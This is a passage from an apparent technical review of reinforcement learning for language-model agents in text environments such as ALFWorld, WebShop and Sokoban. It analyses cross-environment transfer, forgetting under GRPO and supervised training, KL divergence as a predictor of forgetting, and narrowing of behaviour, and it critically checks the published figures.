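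Liu and colleagues report strict success. The untrained score of 28.6 in the other study looks graded, and Xi and colleagues list WebShop among the environments with graded rewards. But *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) gives success rate as the measure for WebShop in AgentGym, the collection from which they took their tasks, so the type of score remains uncertain. If it was graded, an agent could have gained several points by buying something roughly suitable before it ran out of turns. Strict success would not register that improvement, so a difference in scoring could hide a gain, but it could not produce a fall from 34.4% to 15.2%.

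Neither explanation accounts for the last column. ALFWorld tasks either succeed or fail in both studies, and Llama's ability there did not come from the brief WebShop training. Llama's success rate still fell from 25.8% to 10.8% with more WebShop training, while the larger Qwen model lost only 2.4 points and the smaller one gained 9.9. The difference may come from the models themselves, the prompts, the training settings or the limit on turns, which was 20 for all tests in one study and 50 for ALFWorld in the other. Running both Llama and Qwen under the same conditions would settle this, but neither group did.

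### The BabyAI agent that could not shop

The largest loss Xi and colleagues report came after training in BabyAI, when the larger model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. They blame the list of available actions that their version of BabyAI shows at every turn. They say the agent came to depend on the list and got worse at reasoning over long tasks, so it failed to produce valid actions in environments without one.

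The paper's own results do not fit this explanation well. The smaller model trained with the same list, but its WebShop score nearly doubled, from 15.3 to 28.4, so whatever lowered the larger model's score did not affect both sizes. None of the other four environments supplies a list, yet the larger model improved slightly in two of them after BabyAI training. Its fall in WebShop does not look like a chance result of one run, because adding BabyAI training to agents that had already trained in TextCraft or ALFWorld also lowered their WebShop scores, by 15 and 9 points respectively.

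A student course project at Stanford tested the explanation. The students trained Qwen2.5-3B in BabyAI with the list at every turn, then trained another copy with only general examples of the command format. When they hid the list during testing, success fell by 4.8 percentage points for the agent that had trained with it and by 4.2 for the agent that had not. If the first agent had depended on the list, its success should have fallen much more than the other's. Both agents succeeded in 1.3% of ALFWorld games, the same as the untrained model, and adding a list to the ALFWorld prompt did not help.

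The students conclude that the list is not the cause, but their evidence covers only part of the dispute. A success rate of 1.3% is one game in 80, which is too low to show a decline. Training had raised success in BabyAI only from 27% to 32%, so there was little learning to transfer. They also used the smaller model and did not test it on WebShop, where the larger model failed.

The study by Liu and colleagues offers some further evidence that training in one environment can harm performance in others even when the prompt lists the available actions. Their example prompts for all four environments include such a list or, in ScienceWorld, a list of action patterns and objects. The agents had these lists in both training and testing, but still lost ability in other environments.

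Another possibility is that BabyAI rewards a way of choosing actions that doesn't work for shopping. In the example from Xi and colleagues, the list of actions includes whole moves such as "go to red ball 1", so an agent can often succeed by picking the entry that names its goal. A shopper has to compose a search and then compare products that each match part of the request. An agent that has learned to pick the nearest match would buy the wrong product. This is speculation too, and it doesn't explain why the smaller model improved.

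### How agents fail in unfamiliar environments

Xi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to classify the trained agents' failures into eight categories. One was confirmation bias, in which an agent becomes confident that it has found the answer or completed a key step and does not check. Confirmation bias made up more than 10% of failures in every setting, familiar or not. They take this as a sign that trained agents are overconfident and make too little use of feedback from the environment.

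That would matter a lot for correcting beliefs, since an agent that ignores the result of a failed action will not notice its mistake. But the comparison covers only trained agents, in familiar and unfamiliar environments. Without the same count for the untrained models, it can't show that training made them overconfident. The categories also depend on one model's judgement of what went wrong.

The clearest change between settings was in WebShop. Losing track of earlier work, by forgetting results or repeating finished steps, accounted for 4.3% of failures among agents trained there and 21.9% among agents trained in other environments. Agents trained elsewhere also fail more often, so the difference per attempt is even larger. Xi and colleagues suggest that these agents do not carry over an ability to pick out what is relevant on a WebShop page, which contains many products, prices and options.

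### Two predictors of which training does least harm

Liu and colleagues propose that two properties of an environment predict how well an agent trained there keeps its abilities elsewhere. The first is state information richness, or how much the agent has to read at each step, which they measure as the average number of characters in a state. The second is planning complexity, or how hard it is to put together a long enough sequence of actions, which they measure as the average length of an episode, counting every failure as the maximum of 50 steps. They calculate both averages from 128 episodes that the model with the supervised warm-up plays in each environment.

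| Training environment | Characters per state | Average steps | Average change elsewhere, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 |

The last column comes from the success rates above for agents that started from the supervised warm-up. Liu and colleagues instead ranked the training environments on each test and added up the ranks, which gives the same order. ScienceWorld and Sokoban are fairly high on both measures, and training in them did the least harm. WebShop has long states but short episodes, and ALFWorld has the shortest states.

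The realism of the training environment did not seem to affect how well agents did in other environments. The agent trained in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, succeeded in 13.0% of ScienceWorld tasks. The agent trained in ALFWorld succeeded in 10.0%, even though ALFWorld and ScienceWorld both involve opening containers and carrying objects between rooms.

Both measures are cruder than their names. If an agent succeeds in a share $p$ of episodes and its successes take $L$ steps on average, planning complexity is

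$$pL + 50(1-p).$$

An agent that solves 20% of its tasks in 10 steps each gets a value of 42, and so does one that solves 40% in 30 steps each, although its plans are three times as long. The measure mostly reflects how often the model fails. Sorting the four environments by this measure gives the same order as sorting them by the starting model's success rate, from lowest to highest. Three of the environments also have values within two steps of each other.

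Richness has a similar problem. In Liu and colleagues' example of a Sokoban state, the positions of the player, the box, the target and every wall take about 400 characters. Most of the rest is a fixed explanation of the rules and the answer format. If they counted the states in this form, as the average of 3,114 suggests, most of the text the agent saw in the "richest" environment was the same instructions each time.

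A simpler explanation is that the more an agent improves in its training environment, the more it loses in others. ALFWorld training produced the largest gain in its own environment, 60.6 points, and the largest losses elsewhere. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by training the Sokoban agent for twice as long, until its gain in Sokoban reached 68.4 points. Its WebShop success was then 36.9%, still above the 30.5% of the agent trained in ALFWorld. But its ScienceWorld success had dropped to 9.7%, no better than the ALFWorld agent's 10.0%. Longer training in ScienceWorld also deepened the losses in all three other environments. The amount learned therefore seems to explain some of the losses, but it does not fully explain them.

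Four environments are far too few to choose between such explanations. Many properties would rank four environments in roughly the right order, and combining two properties makes a match even easier to find. Neither predictor alone ranks ScienceWorld first. Liu and colleagues call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". Xi and colleagues' results support it only loosely. BabyAI was the easiest environment for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model and the worst one to train it in, as the second predictor would suggest. But the worst training environment for the smaller model was TextCraft, where it scored only 14.5 before training.

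### Adding irrelevant text

Changing an environment gives better evidence than comparing four existing ones. Liu and colleagues made states longer during training only, by adding text irrelevant to the goal, and kept the rules and rewards the same. In ALFWorld, they inserted up to 25 sentences about objects such as a greasy pan or a cracked bowl. In WebShop, they added advertisements and unsuitable products. In Sokoban, they listed things outside the area the player can reach, such as a broken crate behind a collapsed wall.

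The table compares success rates in the other environments, in percent, without and with the added text.

| Starting model and training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief WebShop training, then ALFWorld | – | 15.2 → 23.8 | 14.0 → 11.2 | – |
| Brief WebShop training, then more WebShop | 10.8 → 17.8 | – | 12.8 → 11.0 | – |
| Brief WebShop training, then Sokoban | 20.5 → 21.2 | 15.0 → 24.8 | – | – |
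| Supervised warm-up, then ALFWorld | – | 30.5 → 30.3 | 9.8 → 11.0 | 10.0 → 12.5 |
| Supervised warm-up, then WebShop | 17.0 → 25.8 | – | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.8 → 15.5 |
| Supervised warm-up, then Sokoban | 20.8, from 20.0 | 34.0 → 37.0 | – | 13.0 → 13.0 |

Adding the text raised success in 11 of 15 comparisons, by an average of 2.8 points over all 15, and the agents learned their own environments about as well as without it. The paper also gives percentage improvements, but those for the first starting model do not match its success rates. The added text mainly prevents training from harming performance in other environments, since the agent ended up better than before training in only one case, when WebShop training with the text raised ALFWorld success from 21.9% to 25.8%.

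Liu and colleagues regard this as causal confirmation that richer states make agents more robust. But the agent never had to use the text they added, so the experiment supports the narrower conclusion that practice in ignoring irrelevant text helps an agent keep its abilities in environments where the text looks different. This agrees with the earlier results on new object names, where agents coped well with whatever had varied during training. It doesn't show that adding useful information would have the same effect. Too much irrelevant text also makes the task hard to learn, so Liu and colleagues recommend increasing the amount until success in the training environment starts to fall.

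### Removing written reasoning

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues had agents name an action directly, without reasoning first, in both training and testing. This hurt performance in other environments most after training in ALFWorld. For agents trained there from the first starting model, WebShop success was 15.2% with reasoning and 0.8% without. For those trained from the supervised warm-up, it was 30.5% with reasoning and 1.0% without. Agents trained in ScienceWorld also did worse in ALFWorld without reasoning, succeeding 6.2% of the time compared with 19.8% with it.

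Removing the reasoning lowered success in 13 of the 17 reported pairs. Three of the four exceptions were tests in Sokoban, where agents trained in WebShop or ScienceWorld did 2 to 5 points better without it. The paper's summary figures exaggerate the overall effect, since several are falls of more than 200%, and a success rate can't fall by more than 100%.

Scores in the training environment did not predict this. After training in ALFWorld, the first starting model reached 77.0% there without reasoning and 73.0% with it. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent that answers directly learns shortcuts that work only where it trained, and that having to write out its reasons makes it rely on them less. For example, an agent that writes "I need a knife, and knives are usually in drawers" practises a step that could also apply to a shop, which it would not do by only connecting certain room descriptions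 to "go to drawer 1".

The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of reasoning during training from the benefit of reasoning during the test. A model that must act without reasoning may do badly in an unfamiliar environment even if training did it no harm. Separating the two effects would require the starting models' scores without reasoning, which Liu and colleagues do not report.

Written reasoning can also be wrong about the environment. In one published Sokoban example, the box is directly above the player. The model describes the situation, concludes that it can push the box to the target, and decides to move right, into a wall. The prompt includes the rule that players can't move through walls and the position of that wall.

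### What can carry over when the rules differ

Learning the dynamics of one environment should help in another only to the extent that the two share those dynamics. An agent that has learned that a board holds only one item will have to unlearn that limit if the next kitchen allows three. Learning to predict Sokoban did not help Chen and colleagues' agent in FrozenLake.

Ways of searching for information can transfer further. In the study by Xi and colleagues, the largest gain outside the training environment came from training the larger model in SearchQA and testing it in WebShop, where its score rose from 28.6 to 47.1. In the episode they print, the untrained model pastes the whole shopping request into the search box, gets many irrelevant products and picks one from the wrong category. The agent trained in SearchQA searches for the key details and finds the right item. A habit of writing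 short, specific searches could have helped because such searches work in both environments, while knowing the answers to quiz questions could not have helped with shopping.

The transfer was much weaker in the other direction. WebShop training raised the larger model's SearchQA score by only 2.1 points, perhaps because a shopper can browse a page of results, while a quiz question often takes several searches, each based on the last. Xi and colleagues show the difference in another pair of episodes, where two agents begin a SearchQA task with failed searches. The agent trained in SearchQA makes its query more specific each time and recovers, while the one trained in ALFWorld keeps sending nearly the same query and giving the same answers until it runs out of turns.

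Noticing that an action has failed and trying something else would be useful in any environment. An agent can practise this in ALFWorld, where commands often fail. The agent in this episode had learned to complete about 92% of ALFWorld's tasks, but it did not change its query when the search engine returned nothing useful.

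## What general knowledge and ability is lost

An agent can also lose abilities it had before training. An agent that learns to heat a pancake may get worse at answering astronomy questions, at playing a game it learned earlier, or at finding a second solution when its first one fails. These losses of general knowledge, earlier skills and variety in solutions can occur separately, so each needs its own test.

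### General knowledge after training in a simulated home

Tan and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B on four multiple-choice benchmarks before and after training it in VirtualHome. ARC-Challenge covers school science, PIQA covers how to do everyday physical tasks, and MMLU covers 57 academic and professional subjects. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a short description.

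| Model | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | PIQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B before training | 42% | 57% | 79% | 33% |
| Trained to heat a pancake | 43% | 58% | 79% | 32% |
| Trained on the television task | 43% | 58% | 79% | 30% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the model suffered no significant loss of language understanding. The first three columns support this, but the MMLU result supports it less well. Each MMLU question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the original model scored only 8 points above that. The television agent lost 3 of those 8 points. Its score fell in 42 of the 57 subjects and rose in 10. In philosophy it fell from 37% to 27%, and in international law from 47% to 36%. The standard errors for single subjects are mostly 3 to 5 points, so a change in any one subject is weak evidence, but chance alone is unlikely to lower the scores in so many. The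 agent may not have forgotten any facts, though, because a new preference for one answer letter could also lower scores across many subjects.

A stronger model would have made this a better test, because LLaMA-7B already scored near chance in many subjects and its scores had little room to fall. Multiple-choice tests also don't show whether a model can still write an explanation or follow instructions.

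Tan and colleagues trained only a small, removable adapter, which may have limited the damage. But a small adapter can change behaviour drastically. An adapter of this kind raised success on the tomato and lettuce salad task from 0% to 100%.

### Why online reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised training

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the methods at equal performance on the new task. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and a programming test, and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

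Scores on old tasks hardly changed as GRPO improved performance on the new task, but they fell with supervised training. The drop was steepest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the old ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The size of the weight changes did not do so consistently. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the model before training, $\pi_0$, and the model after it, $\pi$, averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task $\tau$:

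$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\Big[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \ln \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

Here $y$ ranges over the possible responses. All the prompts come from the new task, so one can compute this quantity without testing any old ability.

Policies that earn the same reward can differ greatly in their distance from the original model. Suppose an agent is holding a lettuce in a kitchen with one occupied cutting board and two free ones. Putting the lettuce on either free board earns a reward of 1, and putting it on the occupied board earns nothing. The numbers below are invented.

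| Policy | Occupied board | Left free board | Right free board | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| Nearest policy with 98% success | 2% | 73.5% | 24.5% | 1.68 |
| After training on reward | 2% | 93% | 5% | 1.76 |
| After copying an expert who uses the right board | 2% | 2% | 96% | 2.63 |

The last three policies all succeed 98% of the time. The nearest one keeps the original three-to-one preference for the left board. The third row shows the policy an agent reaches by following the expected policy gradient in very small steps. The agent initially tries the left board three times as often as the right one, so it mostly reinforces a choice it already favoured and ends up close to the nearest policy. Using the right board, as the expert does, works just as well, but copying the expert means reversing a harmless preference.

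Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on a small network trained to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. The network output a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. It had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that ability it lost. A curve based only on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods, compared with 71% for the language models.

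Supervised training on the correct labels calculated to move this network least caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, supervised training on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning itself. Forgetting in these experiments therefore depended on which answers the network learned to give, regardless of the training algorithm.

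Reinforcement learning changes the model less than supervised training does, possibly because it learns from the model's own current outputs or because it also learns from failures. Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods with and without each feature and found that learning from the model's own outputs, rather than learning from failures, preserved old abilities.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that developed SPA, reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing* with four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested them on the other tasks. GRPO improved performance on the target task without noticeable losses on the others, while supervised training caused larger losses. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama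 models learned to follow instructions. The lack of a KL penalty in Tan and colleagues' training is therefore probably not a serious weakness.

Chen and colleagues also ran supervised training on the starting model's own correct answers. In the example above, this would mean discarding attempts at the occupied board and copying the rest. This training caused much more forgetting than GRPO for a similar gain, which is hard to reconcile with the KL explanation because its target is almost exactly the nearest good policy. Repeated training on a fixed sample at a high learning rate probably caused the extra forgetting by moving the model further than the data required. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the models learned less of the target task. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data also reduced the forgetting substantially.

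Both groups worked mostly with questions that a model answers in a single response. The agents described earlier that lost much of their shopping skill after training in ALFWorld were also trained with GRPO, so GRPO can still cause a lot of forgetting, even if it causes less than supervised training does.

### Whether a strong false belief costs more to correct

Reinforcement learning may find a good policy near the original model, but if the model starts out badly wrong, even the nearest good policy is far away. Let $p$ be the model's initial probability of acting correctly. The smallest KL divergence that raises it to 98% is

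$$(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.02} + p\ln\frac{p}{0.98}.$$

The KL divergence is 0.30 if the model starts at 80%, 1.68 if it starts at 40%, as in the example, and 3.82 if it starts at 1%. If KL divergence determines how much a model forgets, then correcting a strong false belief should reduce general ability more than correcting a weak one. This is an inference from the results above, and neither group designed its experiments to test it.

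The two household agents fit the pattern. The untrained model was worse at the television task than at heating a pancake, and the agent trained on the television task lost more on MMLU. But two agents are far too few to establish the pattern, and the tasks differ in other ways.

Chen and colleagues give a more abstract reason for concern. Supervised training and reinforcement learning both minimize the KL divergence between the model and the best policy, but in opposite directions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that, in practice, supervised training draws samples from the target distribution, while reinforcement learning draws them from the model itself. Chen and colleagues simulated both with simple bell curves, using a best policy with two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task.

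When the starting policy had only one peak, over the old knowledge, reinforcement learning caused more forgetting than supervised training. By the time the policy had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new peak, it had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old one, compared with 0.64 under supervised training. When the starting policy already had a second peak that could move to the new task, reinforcement learning left the old knowledge largely intact, while supervised training lost 0.12 of the overlap. Chen and colleagues argue that real language models resemble the second case. In situations where a model gives almost no probability to the right action, it may be closer to the first.

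The conflict may still be mild, because the KL divergence is an average over everything the agent does in the new task. If one decision in twenty requires a correction of 3.82 and the others stay the same, the average is only 0.19. A model whose turning commands are reversed must change its behaviour at many more steps.

Reinforcement learning may also retain old knowledge because it fails to correct the model's mistaken belief about the environment. When every attempt in a GRPO group fails, the reward produces no update, so the model forgets nothing. A strong KL penalty has a related effect because it makes the correction harder to learn.

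### Forgetting after training to predict outcomes

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* measures how much a model forgets after learning to predict the results of its actions. The table compares Qwen2.5-7B's scores before and after it learned to predict ALFWorld's observations, either by supervised training on the exact words or by RWML, which rewards predictions similar in meaning to the actual observation.

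| Benchmark | Before | Supervised | RWML |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 77.3 | 67.2 | 74.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 71.3 | 68.4 | 69.3 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 75.4 | 71.6 | 75.4 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 91.7 | 90.5 | 91.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 32.8 | 25.3 | 28.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 19.2 | 15.4 | 16.5 |

The average loss was 4.9 points with supervised training and 1.9 with RWML. For Qwen3-8B, trained on the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench, the losses were 1.3 and 0.5 points. Some of these differences are small in absolute terms. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so the supervised model's loss there amounts to fifteen questions and RWML's to eight.

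The ten-point fall on MMLU-Redux is the largest loss. The supervised model was trained to answer without written reasoning, but this probably explains little of the fall. If the model now skipped written reasoning in general, its school arithmetic score should have dropped sharply, but it fell by only 1.2 points.

The researchers also counted how many weights had changed by more than 0.1%. Supervised training changed many more weights than RWML did, and the researchers suggest that this contributed to the forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues' finding about weight changes is a reason to be cautious about that explanation.

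This comparison measures how much general knowledge and ability a model loses when it learns predictions by either of two methods, not when it learns a task from reward. RWML improved the model's knowledge of what happens in simulated kitchens but made its answers about science and programming slightly worse, even though the model learned online and the correct predictions came from the environment.

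### Skill in environments learned earlier

Xi and colleagues tested whether an agent keeps a skill while it learns the next one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO in one environment until its performance levelled off, then trained it in a second and tested it in the first again. The table covers all 20 ordered pairs of their five environments. Each row gives the score in the first environment before and after training in the second.

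| First environment | Before | After WebShop | After SearchQA | After TextCraft | After ALFWorld | After BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 86.5 | – | 85.1 | 86.3 | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| SearchQA | 46.1 | 46.2 | – | 46.2 | 42.9 | 45.4 |
| TextCraft | 80.9 | 77.0 | 71.6 | – | 76.5 | 74.9 |
| ALFWorld | 92.0 | 87.8 | 90.6 | 91.2 | – | 85.6 |
| BabyAI | 88.8 | 90.7 | 89.4 | 88.6 | 89.3 | – |

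The score fell in 15 of the 20 pairs, and the average change across all 20 was a loss of 2.0 points. Xi and colleagues highlight one of the mildest cases, an agent that lost only 0.2 points in WebShop after going on to train in TextCraft. TextCraft skill was the least durable. It fell by 9.3 points after training in SearchQA, about a fifth of what the agent had gained from TextCraft training. The loss of 3.2 points in SearchQA after ALFWorld training is also about a fifth of the original gain, because SearchQA training had raised the score by only 14.9 points.

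These losses are much smaller than those in Liu and colleagues' study, where a shopping skill acquired in 20 training steps roughly halved after ALFWorld training. Xi and colleagues' agent had trained fully in WebShop and lost 0.5 points after ALFWorld training. Thorough training may make a skill more durable, but the two studies also used different models and settings.

Training in the first environment also usually lowered the score in the second. Compared with agents trained only in the second environment, Xi and colleagues' agents scored lower in 15 of the 20 pairs, by 2.3 points on average, and in every pair where the second environment was WebShop or SearchQA. The worst case was BabyAI after ALFWorld, at 75.6 instead of 88.8. Xi and colleagues summarise the results more favourably, reporting that agents generally did as well in the second environment as agents trained only there, or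 better.

Xi and colleagues also trained agents in all five environments one after another, trying only a few of the 120 possible orders. The final performance was comparable to that of an agent trained on a mixture of all five, and the order made little difference overall. However, forgetting of ALFWorld and SearchQA was more pronounced in these longer sequences.

### What a supervised warm-up protects

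Practice before reinforcement learning can make some skills more durable. Liu and colleagues' warm-up used expert demonstrations from ScienceWorld and episodes that a model had played itself in ALFWorld and WebShop, but nothing from Sokoban. The table compares the change in success, relative to its starting level, between the model with only brief WebShop training and the model with the warm-up.

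| Reinforcement learning in | Tested in | In the warm-up? | Change without warm-up | Change with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | yes | −56% | −11% |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | yes | −21% | −9% |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | yes | −58% | −22% |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | no | +12% | −31% |
| WebShop | Sokoban | no | +2% | −36% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a warm-up consolidates knowledge of the environments it includes but makes other abilities more likely to deteriorate in later training. The evidence for the first claim is fairly consistent, but the evidence for the second comes from a single environment where success was low throughout, and the two falls of about a third amount to only four and five percentage points. The warm-up might also have weakened whatever the model used for Sokoban without having a similar effect on other abilities.

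The ALFWorld and WebShop episodes still included failures, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that exposure to an environment's dynamics is enough to consolidate knowledge of it. But the original Llama model almost never succeeded in WebShop, while the warmed-up model succeeded 38.3% of the time, so the episodes probably came from the version that had already learned to shop. If so, the warm-up also let the model copy successful behaviour, and its protection may have nothing to do with learning what actions do.

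### Variety of behaviour

Training can raise an agent's average success rate while reducing the number of different problems it solves. Researchers detect this with pass@k, the share of problems that an agent solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose an agent solves each of 100 puzzles 10% of the time. Its pass@8 is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%. If training raises its success rate to 80% on 30 of the puzzles and lowers it to zero on the rest, its average success rate rises from 10% to 24%, but its pass@8 falls to 30%.

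In Sokoban, the average success of the agent trained with plain PPO rose while its pass@8 fell. Dividing average success by pass@8 gives a rough idea of how reliably the agent solved the puzzles it could solve at all. This ratio rose from about 35% to 75%, so the agent had become more reliable on a smaller set of puzzles. With SPA, both average success and pass@8 rose. These results come from single runs of a small model in one game. Xi and colleagues cite other work, mostly on single-turn tasks, in which reinforcement learning similarly reduced the range of a model's behaviour.

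A small KL divergence does not prevent this narrowing. In the example with three cutting boards, training on reward left the agent with a KL divergence of 1.76 from the original model, only slightly more than the nearest good policy's 1.68. But the agent chose the right-hand board only 5% of the time, compared with 24.5% under the nearest good policy. Both policies would earn the same reward until something made the left-hand board unusable. The narrower agent would then need about five times as many attempts, on average, to try the right-hand board. The collapse in *RAGEN* was an extreme case of the same narrowing.

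### Calibration and safety

A model is well calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Training on reward does not preserve calibration unless the reward depends on the probabilities themselves. In the game with the key and the hammer, for example, the agents' probabilities no longer matched the true odds after GRPO training. Those probabilities were action beliefs, so the result doesn't show whether the agents would also have become overconfident when asked to predict what would happen.

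Tan and colleagues' four benchmarks and the six in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* do not test calibration or whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Chen and colleagues included two safety test sets because fine-tuning often erodes safety behaviour, but they trained their models on instructions, general knowledge and arithmetic, not as agents in an environment. Their main comparison also averages the safety results with those from other tasks, so a small average loss could hide a larger loss in safety.
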